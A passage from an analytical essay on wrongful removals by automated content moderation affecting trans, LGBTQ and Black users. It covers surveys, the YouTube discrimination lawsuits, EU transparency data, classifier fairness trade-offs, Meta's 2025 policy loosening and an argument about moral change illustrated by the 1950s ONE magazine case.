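| Offensive content, or content called offensive | 17% | 8% | 13% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Content removed as adult although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
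| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Content about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Conservative participants in the survey more often described posts that did break a rule, such as false claims about Covid-19, while trans participants more often described posts that the rules allowed. One trans participant had posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped, which the site permitted, and another had shared an educational blog about genital surgery on Facebook. A site could therefore remove both groups' posts at high rates but be wrong more often about trans users' posts.

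The researchers draw a similar but weaker contrast for Black participants. Eleven of the 100 had lost posts about racism or racial justice, and another eleven descriptions concerned adult content that broke the rules. Some people may be included in both counts.

Some removals of trans participants' content may also have followed the rules. A hate-speech policy that protects every race and gender covers insults against men and white people, so removing such insults could be correct enforcement of a rule that some users think is unfair. Not every mistake had to do with being trans. One participant lost videos of their cats playing with feathers because a site labelled the videos sexual.

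The researchers had to make these judgements from users' own descriptions, without seeing the posts. They disclose that all of them are politically liberal and none is Black. The descriptions also don't show whether software or a person removed the content. Of those who had lost content, 68% thought the platform had removed it and about 23% blamed a user acting as a moderator, but "the platform" could mean a classifier or an employee.

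Later works sometimes treat the survey as stronger evidence than it is. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) cites it as part of the "clear evidence" that wrongful removals disproportionately harm groups such as Black people. The survey found no significant racial difference in content removals. It did find one in account removals, but some of those removals may have been justified.

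There is even less evidence about young people. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithmic bias as a documented harm that operates partly through content moderation. But only 12 of its 67 sources have direct evidence from LGBTQ young people, and those concern chatbots, virtual reality and similar tools. None measured how often platforms removed young people's posts.

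### Posts about experiencing racism

Studying posts directly avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on what people remember or choose to report. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) examined posts in which people on a neighbourhood social network described being the target of racism. They report that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic.

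The result fits earlier findings about identity terms. Someone who describes a racist incident usually has to mention race and may repeat the insult, and a classifier that reacts to those words can mislabel the victim's account as abuse. The result is stronger evidence than tests on invented sentences because people wrote these posts for their neighbours. It doesn't show how many posts were removed, since the network did not necessarily take down a post that one of the five algorithms flagged.

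Users also flagged the same kind of post disproportionately. Replacing a classifier with user reports would therefore leave much of the problem in place, and a classifier trained on those reports could end up flagging the same posts. Review by a trained moderator might help if the moderator did not share the users' reaction.

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment on people who only witnessed the suppression. Black Americans who saw it viewed the community and their own place in it more negatively. A wrongful removal can therefore harm people who never posted anything, and a count of lost posts would not include that harm.

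When the researchers then presented the community guidelines differently, users across the political spectrum became less likely to silence the disclosures. A site could make such a change cheaply, though it would need to check that users kept reporting real abuse. The attempt to make Google's guard model allow reclaimed slurs suggests that rewording may be less effective with software.

### Two lawsuits against YouTube

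Creators have twice asked American courts to decide whether YouTube's filters discriminate. In August 2019, LGBTQ creators sued in Divino Group v. Google, accusing YouTube of "censoring, demonetizing, or otherwise interfering with" their videos because of their identity or views (quoted in Goldman, 2022, *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube's Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*).

Nine creators of African American, Mexican or Puerto Rican descent filed *Newman v. Google* in June 2020. According to *Newman v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), they alleged that YouTube profiled them by race and used this to hide their videos in Restricted Mode, withhold advertising and keep them out of search results and recommendations. Judges in the same federal district permanently dismissed both cases in 2023 without a trial.

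| Claim | Case | Why it failed | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Both | YouTube is not part of the government | Law |
| Free speech under California's constitution | Divino | The doctrine covers physical property, and no court had extended it to the internet | Law |
| False advertising | Divino | Statements about moderation policy are not commercial advertising | Law |
| California discrimination and unfair business practice laws | Divino | Federal law shields YouTube | Law |
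| Duty to perform a contract in good faith | Divino | YouTube made the relevant promise after the creators sued | Law and timing |
| Federal ban on racial discrimination in contracts | Newman | The creators gave no facts showing intent | Missing facts |
| Breach of a promise of equal treatment | Newman | The creators gave no adequate facts showing unequal treatment | Missing facts, and partly timing |

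Most of the Divino claims would have failed regardless of the creators' evidence. The First Amendment restricts governments, and Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi ruled that YouTube is a private company (MediaPost, *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*). On the advertising claim, she followed a ruling against Prager University, a conservative group that had also complained about Restricted Mode (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *LGBTQ Content Creators' False Advertising Claims Against YouTube Fail*).

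Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many lawsuits over other people's content, blocked the claims under California's discrimination and business laws. According to Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube*, the creators asked DeMarchi to reconsider this point after another court's decision, but she declined.

The creators' remaining claim was that YouTube had breached its duty of good faith. They relied on a sentence in its Community Guidelines saying that the company applies its rules "to everyone equally", whatever the subject or the creator's background. YouTube apparently added the sentence in 2021, two years after the creators sued, so YouTube could not have broken that promise before they filed. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wondered in *Court Finally Rejects "Discrimination" Lawsuit Against YouTube*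 why a company facing such lawsuits would add it. None of these rulings decided whether YouTube's software had treated LGBTQ creators worse than others.

### The missing comparison in Newman

The Newman rulings came closer to that question. In 2021 Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the federal race claim because the creators had not alleged facts showing that YouTube discriminated on purpose. Some of the videos hidden in Restricted Mode still carried advertising and had earned thousands of dollars. Koh reasoned that YouTube would have cut off that money too if race had motivated it, according to Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators' Race-Based Discrimination Suit*. This is a fair argument against deliberate discrimination, but it doesn't rule out software that unintentionally misjudges one group's videos more often.

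Judge Vince Chhabria, who took over the case, thought YouTube's promise of equal treatment could be binding and that an algorithm could plausibly discriminate by race. But the creators had to give facts suggesting that this had happened to them. They alleged that YouTube had wrongly restricted "more than half" or "nearly all" of some creators' videos, without saying how similar videos by other people had fared. In his November 2022 order, *Newman v. Google LLC* (FindLaw), Chhabria explained that if YouTube makes similar mistakes about as often with many different users, it is not treating anyone differently. YouTube's figure of 12 million restored videos doesn't allow that comparison of error rates either.

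A gay creator's allegation impressed Chhabria more. The creator said YouTube had explained by phone that its algorithm rejected a holiday special for advertising because it involved the "gay thing", which it classed as shocking and sexually explicit. Chhabria accepted that this plausibly described YouTube treating that user differently, but one advertising decision could not support a case about removals, restrictions and payments across the site.

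The creators' last attempt relied on a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones that they attributed to white users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023) explains why Chhabria found the chart useless:

- Large corporations had posted 26 of the 58 videos, and the creators had counted them as white without a good reason.
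- Some pairs had almost nothing in common. The chart matched a discussion of Halle Bailey's casting as the Little Mermaid with a man playing a holiday-themed video game.
- Other differences had an obvious explanation. Osiris Ley's tutorial on Donald Trump's make-up joked about the Ku Klux Klan, while the white creators' versions did not.

The videos in a few pairs were more alike. YouTube restricted another of Ley's tutorials, which showed realistic wounds, but not equally graphic tutorials by a white creator. But the chart did not show whether YouTube had restricted either creator's other videos, so the difference could have been a random mistake. Several of the restrictions also predated YouTube's promise.

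The creators also alleged that YouTube staff had admitted at a 2017 meeting that the company's tools targeted marginalised users. Chhabria gave this little weight because the complaint barely quoted what anyone said, and because the algorithm could have changed a lot in the four years between the meeting and YouTube's promise.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. YouTube therefore never had to prove that its error rates were equal, and these rulings do not show that its software was unbiased.

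### Could better evidence have won?

In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, Goldman doubts that plaintiffs could prove this kind of discrimination without direct evidence, such as a document recording a biased decision. YouTube is so large that it makes millions of mistakes, and any group can hire a statistician to find a small gap in how it is treated. Goldman also argues that the same law firm undermined its case by bringing similar suits for conservatives, LGBTQ people and people of colour, since a site can't discriminate against everyone.

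The objection about small gaps is reasonable, but a court could require a large gap instead of rejecting statistics altogether. The argument about the law firm is weaker, because a filter can have higher false positive rates for several groups at once than it has for everyone else.

Creators can collect useful evidence about Restricted Mode without YouTube's help, because anyone can turn it on and see which videos disappear. They could choose videos on the same subjects by two groups of creators, ask people who don't know who made them which ones follow the rules, and count how many of the acceptable videos are hidden in each group. If YouTube hid 40% of one group's acceptable videos and 30% of the other's, about 350 videos from each group would usually be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. Lost advertising is harder to study because outsiders can't easily see YouTube's decisions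 about ads.

The plaintiffs might have lost even if they had shown a clear gap. Chhabria read YouTube's promise to mean that it would treat similar videos alike regardless of who made them. YouTube could keep that promise while using a filter that hid most coming-out stories, whoever posted them, even though most of the burden would fall on LGBTQ creators. New York City's human rights commission could challenge Tumblr's ban over its effects because the city's law does not require proof of intent.

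### What EU records reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act has made moderation decisions much easier to count. In September 2026, its public database listed roughly 1.6 billion decisions from the previous 180 days as made by software alone. The records include the platform's reasons but not the post, so researchers can't check whether the platform was right. The Act also bars platforms from including personal data, which protects users but prevents anyone from sorting the records by the author's race, sexuality or gender identity.

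Platforms must separately report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Reversals are evidence of mistakes, but a poor measure of which groups those mistakes affect most. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups and corrects every mistake that users appeal. If one group appeals 10% of its removals and the other 2%, the platform will record 100 reversals for the first group and 20 for the second. A group whose members have stopped appealing would therefore appear to suffer fewer wrongful removals. Instagram's figure for reversed nudity removals has the same limitation.

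The notices that platforms must send to individual users may be more useful than the public totals, because they disclose any use of automation. Researchers could recruit volunteers willing to state their identity, then collect their notices, their removed posts and a sample of their posts that stayed up. Independent readers could judge which posts followed the rules. That would show how often each group lost acceptable posts, and how often software made the decision, without the platform having to record anyone's identity.

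## What looser filtering costs the groups that filters protect

Looser filtering can reduce wrongful removals, but the people whose posts are wrongly removed are also frequent targets of the abuse that filters catch. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation that tracks hate, surveys a nationally representative sample of Americans every year. In its *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), 22% of respondents reported severe harassment on social media in the previous 12 months, up from 18% a year earlier. The Jerusalem Post reported that LGBTQ+ people were the most harassed minority, followed by Black and then Muslim Americans. Since 47% of Muslim respondents had experienced harassment, the rates for the other two groups must have been at least that high.

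Trans people may face the most online harassment. According to KSL's *Over half of Americans have faced online hate, survey finds*, 76% of transgender respondents to the 2023 survey reported harassment, compared with 47% of other LGBTQ+ people and 38% of Black Americans. KSL presents these as lifetime figures, but two of them are lower than the 52% rate for all Americans, so some may cover only a year.

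### Whether abuse silences people

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg argued that Facebook's rules against harassment protected speech, because frightened users censor themselves. ADL likewise said in 2025 that people who face abuse over their identity too often withdraw from social media. Both effects are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for the abuse itself.

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested filters in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of them with a filter. The 2022 filter hid comments only after a user had reported them, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. The second filter, tested from November 2023, hid posts and comments from the newsfeed almost as soon as they appeared if Perspective scored them at 0.70 or higher, and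 views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how often they wrote something offensive.

The trials could detect very small average effects, so they are good evidence that hiding rude posts does not make the typical user more talkative. They are weaker evidence about targets of abuse. In the first trial, users without the filter saw only about 2.4 offensive comments on average in 30 days. Someone who receives slurs every day might react differently, but a change among a few such people would barely move the average. The researchers looked for differences between users in that trial by activity and exposure to offensive comments, but not by race or sexuality.

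Removing content may do more to reduce hate than hiding it. Grüning and Katsaros cite research showing that Reddit's 2015 ban on several high-profile forums reduced hate speech among the users who stayed. They also cite research linking a German law on illegal posts to fewer hateful posts and hate crimes.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose an imaginary site has 10,000 comments, of which 500 are abusive. Its filter removes everything that scores above a threshold.

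| Threshold | Acceptable comments removed | Abusive comments removed | Abusive comments left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 475 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 190 | 350 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 250 | 250 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 saves 285 acceptable comments and lets through 50 more abusive ones, or nearly six saved for each one let through. Raising it again to 0.9 saves only 95 more and lets through another 100 abusive ones. The first increase has the better ratio because comments that score just above 0.7 are mostly harmless, while abuse is more common above 0.8.

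Whether a threshold of 0.9 is better than 0.8 depends on how much worse it is to receive an abusive comment than to lose an acceptable one. The answer may vary, since a death threat does more harm than a rude joke, and a deleted request for help matters more than a deleted comment about football. Looser filtering may also help and harm the same people. If the filter misclassifies African American English and much of the abuse is racist, most of the restored comments are by Black users, who also receive most of the extra abuse.

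### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

A score is equally calibrated if comments with the same score are equally likely to be abusive whichever group they concern, so that 80% of comments scoring 0.8, for example, are abusive in every group. Error rates are equal if the false positive and false negative rates are the same for every group. When abuse is more common in one group of comments than in another, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result at about the same time.

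In Jigsaw's forum data, 28% of comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of comments overall. These shares show how the conflict arises. A hypothetical filter catches 80% of the toxic comments in each group and is right about 80% of the comments it flags.

| | Comments mentioning gay or lesbian people | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
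| Toxic comments | 2,800 | 800 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 2,240 | 640 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 560 | 160 |
| Flagged comments that were toxic | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 1.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both columns, yet harmless comments about gay people are more than four times as likely to get one. In general, if *p* is the share of comments that are toxic:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share of toxic comments caught

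If precision and the share caught are the same for both groups, the false positive rate has to be higher where *p* is higher.

The conflict does not depend on a threshold. Suppose toxic comments have the same average score, *t*, in both groups, and harmless comments have the same average score, *h*. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score must equal its share of toxic comments, so *p* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*h*. For an imperfect score, this rearranges to:

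*h* ÷ (1 − *t*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if more of one group's comments are toxic. Only a perfect score, which gives every harmless comment 0 and every toxic comment 1, avoids the contradiction.

A site could use a higher threshold for comments about gay people so that their false positive rate matched that of other comments. It would then miss more of the abuse aimed at gay people. Someone has to choose between these outcomes as long as the score is imperfect.

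But a company cannot use the theorem to excuse every gap. An early classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score was badly calibrated as well as unequal, and adding harmless training examples reduced that error. If annotators mislabel friendly posts, part of the apparent difference in abuse between groups may not be real. The conflict also matters less as accuracy improves. If precision in the example rose from 80% to 95%, the false positive rates would fall to 1.6% and 0.4%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the filter would remove far fewer acceptable comments.

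### What Meta changed in January 2025

The closest thing to a field test of looser filtering began in January 2025, when Meta limited its proactive enforcement to illegal content and severe violations and began to rely more on user reports for the rest. The change affected its rules on violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Meta said it would keep proactively hiding bullying from teenagers.

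Meta also loosened its hateful conduct policy. Sugg (2026) notes in *Meta platforms ranked among worst for LGBTQ+ safety in new GLAAD report* that the policy now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* quotes company talking points that list "trans people don't exist" and "gay people are sinners" among the permitted statements. EFF saw promise in less automated flagging and more staff for appeals but condemned these allowances.

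Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content across Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million pieces of bullying, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). On Facebook alone, the quarterly figure for hate fell 79%, from 5.8 million in late 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that when an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, for a plausible explanation of this fall, he replied, "I truly don't know."

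### Fewer mistakes

By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). SMEX, a digital-rights group, objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was removing less content. The arithmetic supports SMEX. If a platform cuts its removals from 100 to 40, and the share that are wrong falls from 15% to 10%, mistakes drop from 15 to 4. They would have dropped to 6 even if accuracy had not improved.

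Looser filtering still helps people whose posts would otherwise be removed. Good told the commission that after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Jewish users complained that Meta was removing their posts against antisemitism. This is one official's account, but it fits research showing that classifiers mistake descriptions of prejudice for prejudice.

Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. If that rate applied to hate speech on Facebook, acting on 4.6 million fewer items a quarter would spare roughly 0.5 to 0.9 million acceptable posts and leave up 3.7 to 4.1 million that broke the old rules. The acceptable share was probably larger, because Meta switched off the systems that made the most mistakes. Meta's rules now allow some of the posts that broke the old ones, but those posts are no less hurtful to a trans person who reads them.

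### What Meta's figures show about abuse

Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. It reported little change overall, with several exceptions.

| Period | Change | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| First quarter of 2025 | Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
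| Second quarter of 2025 | Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose again | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Bullying rose on Facebook | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| First half of 2026 | Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

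The figures for violent content are the clearest sign of a trade-off, because Meta itself attributed the second-quarter increase to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. It then took extra steps to limit the increase. The figures fell in late 2025 after Meta adjusted its detection software, which also suggests that filtering affects how much violent content people see.

Meta says the prevalence of hate did not rise during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* reports that Good put hateful conduct at roughly 0.02% of content. But Meta measures prevalence against its current rules. A post calling gay people mentally ill could have counted as hateful in 2024 but not in 2025, so people could have seen more such posts while the official figure stayed flat.

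Meta does not track which groups hateful conduct targets, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*. If attacks on trans people made up 5% of all hateful content, doubling them would raise the overall rate only from 0.02% to 0.021%. Meta's figures therefore cannot show whether the groups that lost protection now face more abuse.

### What users and outside researchers found

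Three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, tried to fill this gap with a survey. Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025), in *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, surveyed Meta users who belonged to groups that its policies protect. GLAAD puts the number at more than 7,000, from 86 countries, although the cover of the report says "over 5,000". The Advocate gives the main results:

- 72% saw more hate aimed at protected groups;
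- more than 25% had been direct targets of hate or harassment;
- 92% felt less protected from harmful content;
- 77% felt less safe expressing themselves.

The last figure is the most direct evidence that the changes discouraged speech, but it measures how people felt rather than how much they posted. The groups recruited respondents by email and social media, which probably attracted people who already disliked the changes. Participants were mostly women and LGBTQ people, with an average age of 50, according to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*. The survey asked whether they had been targets since January 2025, but it can't show an increase without a matching figure for 2024. GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* also presents the 72% as the share who had witnessed harmful content in their feeds, but The Advocate puts that share at 66%.

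In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a comparison of Facebook comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes. Its researchers used language models to classify nearly 8 million comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that the total number of comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, which makes it possible to calculate rates.

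| Type of comment | Before | After | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% → 0.14% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 0.31% → 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% → 0.71% |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.1% → 1.4% |

The number of abusive comments more than tripled, but their share of all comments rose by about 28%. The rate of bullying stayed about the same, while the rates of threats and hate rose by roughly two-thirds. The number of abusive comments may matter more to a lawmaker who reads them, but the rate is more useful for judging the filters, because Meta had also begun recommending more political posts, which brought in more comments of every kind.

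Even the higher rates may have other causes. A new president took office in the same month, and lawmakers receive different abuse than ordinary LGBTQ or Black users do. The models' labels were about 79% accurate. *How Meta’s new Content Moderation Policies affect Gender-based Violence* found that toxic language began to rise in mid-December 2024, before Meta's announcement, although it then stayed 30–40% above its November level.

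CCDH's figures also raise doubts about replacing software with user reports. Automated removals fell by 17.8 million, from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose by only half a million. Even if every extra report had led to a removal, reports would have made up for less than 3% of the drop.

Reporting does not guarantee action, either. ADL's researchers reported to Instagram 253 accounts and posts that they considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 19 (7.5%), according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). In 20 cases Instagram said it lacked the capacity to review the report. ADL chose the items and did not run the same test before 2025, so the result shows that reporting often failed but not that it had become less effective.

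Wrongful suppression has also continued. Sugg reports that more than 50 groups working on queer advocacy or abortion access say Meta has restricted or removed their accounts. Meta said it had restored more than half of the accounts that campaigners highlighted. LGBTQ users could be getting more abuse and still losing acceptable posts, because the two kinds of error come from partly separate systems and rules.

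### Remedies outside the classifier

Some remedies try to reduce one kind of error without accepting more of the other. GLAAD asks platforms to protect LGBTQ people better and suppress them less, partly by using AI to flag posts for human review instead of removing them automatically. A company as rich as Meta may be able to afford this. The 35 million automated removals in CCDH's figures come to about 190,000 a day. If each check took a minute, roughly 400 people working eight-hour shifts could review them all, though Meta would need more people to cover breaks, different languages and the flagged posts that reviewers cleared.

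Abusive posts would stay up while they waited for review, unless the platform hid them in the meantime. Reviewers can also misread posts, as the software does. Meta has not published how much of the drop in its mistakes came from extra layers of review. It uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when they clearly follow the rules, which gives reviewers more time for difficult cases.

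Appeals can restore posts that were wrongly removed and take down posts that were wrongly left up. Meta left up at least four antisemitic posts during the Australian hearings, then removed them when someone asked for a review, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. Meta also lets users clear a first minor violation by completing a short course on the rules. Over three months in 2025, at least 80% of users who started the course finished it, and Meta removed more than two million penalties from users' records. Nearly half of the respondents said they had not known the rule. The course makes enforcement less harsh without leaving abusive posts up, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal when the user did nothing wrong.

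The Nextdoor trials suggest that labelling or hiding a post can be only slightly gentler than deleting it. Users in the first trial could reveal hidden comments with a switch, but they used it less than 1% of the time it appeared. A wrongly hidden comment therefore loses most of its audience even though it remains on the site. Hiding may also deter abuse less than removal does. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook comments in which removal, with a notice to the author, made people less likely to post similar comments later, while hiding had no significant effect.

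Few people used the switch, which also suggests a problem with letting users set their own filters. If most people never change the default, the company still decides what nearly everyone sees. A strict default would keep most of the false positives, and a lenient one would leave many targets of abuse unprotected.

Community moderators may understand local language better than a distant contractor, but they may also share their neighbours' prejudices. For its first trial, Nextdoor trained the filter to predict which comments its volunteer moderators would vote to remove. If those moderators reacted to comments describing racism as the users in Lee and colleagues' study did, the filter would learn to hide such comments.

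Platforms can also act before anyone posts. In a large randomised trial on Twitter, prompts that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply made them less likely to send it and reduced their offensive tweets afterwards. On Nextdoor, showing people a single screen of guidelines when they joined a community reduced the number of comments that others reported. A mistaken prompt delays the author by a few seconds but doesn't remove the post. But if the prompts come from a classifier that wrongly flags African American English as offensive, Black users will see them more often, and some may rewrite or abandon inoffensive messages.

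## Whether the cases show that protective rules can slow moral change

When a filter wrongly removes a post, the author loses an audience and some readers lose something they wanted to see. There may also be a slower harm. If filters hide what an unpopular group says about itself, other people may take longer to discover that they have misjudged the group. The argument for this has four premises:

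1. People who write a rule against harmful or indecent material rely on what they currently regard as harmful or indecent.
2. A group that seeks moral recognition often has to say or show things that most people still regard that way.
3. People correct their moral views partly by encountering such speech.
4. Software can apply a rule to almost everything people post.

If all four are true, a protective rule that software enforces widely can slow the correction of moral views. One clear case would show that this can happen, but it would take much more evidence to show that today's filters have slowed moral change.

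### Why moral change might depend on speech

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they are infallible, because they decide the question for others without letting them hear the other side. He thought this most dangerous when people call the opinion immoral. The Athenians who put Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young honestly believed he was guilty. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill admired, persecuted Christians because he thought their religion would break the ties holding society together. These examples suit an argument about protective rules because both the Athenians and Marcus Aurelius wanted to protect people.

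Mill also argued that truth does not always defeat persecution. It can be "thrown back for centuries", and its only real advantage is that someone will eventually rediscover it. He worried about rules on tone too, because people who are losing an argument tend to find their opponent intemperate, so a ban on intemperate language would mainly restrict unpopular opinions. Perspective rated some drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists, which fits that worry because the tool measured rudeness.

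But Mill was writing about opinions, and many of the posts that filters hide, such as a selfie or a friendly greeting, don't state one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a broader account of how moral views change in the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). She argues that powerful people bias moral rules in their own favour, so the correction has to come from those who live under the rules. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were better off than workers in the North. The best answer was that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south to be enslaved. On this account, a video of a lesbian couple reading their wedding vows could change minds without arguing for anything.

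Anderson thinks even sympathetic outsiders are a poor substitute for the people affected. The French abolitionist Nicolas de Condorcet wanted equal rights for women immediately but would have kept many people in slavery for decades. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) finds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the US won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

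Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, disputes part of this history. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Most of the people who signed petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Tam argues that many of them already knew the trade was wrong, and that the campaign moved them by appealing to national honour. If so, reform can succeed without much speech from the group itself. The campaign still depended on speech, though, through pamphlets, published testimony and public meetings. A filter that hides posts containing the word "gay" also hides posts by allies.

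### The magazine the Post Office would not deliver

A 1950s case shows how a rule against indecency can block a group's attempt to explain itself. *ONE: The Homosexual Magazine* began publication in Los Angeles in 1953 and soon had a circulation of around 2,000, according to Legacy Project Chicago's *One, Inc. v. Olesen SCOTUS Ruling Upholds Mailing of LGBT Literature*. The Post Office held up the August 1953 issue, whose cover asked "Homosexual Marriage?", for three weeks. It withheld the October 1954 issue permanently, as Mauro (2014) recounts in *High Court's First Gay-Issues Ruling*, and the magazine sued.

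The Ninth Circuit's *One, Incorporated v. Olesen* (1957) lists three items the trial judge objected to. He found a short story, "Sappho Remembered", obscene because it was "lustfully stimulating to the homosexual reader". He also objected to a satirical poem for its "filthy" language and to an advertisement for a Swiss magazine because the advertisement told readers where to obtain obscene material.

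Eric Julber's *Appellant's Opening Brief*, written for the magazine *ONE*, goes through the story passage by passage. In one of the most physical passages, a woman touches the hair at another woman's temple. Julber argued that nearly all modern fiction described love between men and women more graphically, and that the Post Office was enforcing the law more strictly against *ONE* than against other publishers. A Supreme Court clerk later made a similar comparison, reasoning that if the story promoted lesbianism, some stories in *Ladies' Home Journal* probably promoted adultery.

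The appeal judges acknowledged that morals are "not static like the everlasting hills", but they thought they had to define words such as "obscene" by "today's moral dictionary". This reasoning is very close to the first premise. They also held that an article could be indecent even if a particular group did not think so. The trial judge had gone further and rejected the suggestion that "homosexuals should be recognized as a segment of our people". A dispute about postal rules had become a ruling on the recognition the magazine was asking for, as one would expect from the second premise.

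On 13 January 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* with a single sentence. It gave no reasons beyond citing *Roth v. United States*, a 1957 case which had defined obscenity as material appealing to "prurient interest". Mauro reports that the justices had privately split 5–4. OutHistory's *US Supreme Court Rules Gay Publication Not Obscene* credits the ruling with freeing LGBT organisations to publish without fear of postal or police censorship.

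The case supports the first two premises well. It is weaker evidence that the rule slowed moral change, because the magazine kept publishing and won after a little over three years. The threat of seizure may have mattered more than the seizures themselves. The withheld issue included an article on what the law allowed people to mail, so its editors were clearly thinking about those limits.

### Broken rules and rules that worked as written

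A filter that restricts speech its owner's rules allow is weak support for the argument that protective rules can slow moral change, because the owner already agrees that the speech is acceptable. Supporting the argument requires cases in which the rules themselves restricted the speech.

| Case | What hid the speech | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's engineering fault | Software that broke YouTube's policy | YouTube restored 12 million videos about five weeks after complaints spread |
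| Instagram's LGBTQ hashtags | A block that broke Meta's policy | Meta lifted it after User Mag asked, but it had lasted months |
| YouTube's limits on sensitive subjects | The rules, or YouTube's interpretation of them | YouTube rewrote them within about three months |
| Tumblr's nudity ban | The rule | Tumblr allowed nudity again after almost four years, but not explicit sex |
| Meta's rule on "female nipples" | The rule | By June 2026, Meta had implemented the Oversight Board's 2023 request only in part |
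| The Post Office and *ONE* | The rule, as officials and two courts read it | The Supreme Court reversed the decision after more than three years |

The companies corrected the clearest errors fairly quickly once someone complained, but most of the rules took years to change. Automation made the errors easier to correct, since one fix restored millions of videos.

Toxicity classifiers are an exception, since Jigsaw only partly corrected its model's tendency to score the word "gay" as toxic. Jigsaw had no rule that the word was toxic. The first premise therefore understates the problem, because a filter trained on old text can lag behind the moral views of the company that runs it.

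The second premise fits the recent cases less well than it fits *ONE*. By 2017 YouTube's executives were embarrassed that the site had hidden wedding vows and coming-out stories. These videos may still have shocked some viewers, but the company already considered them acceptable.

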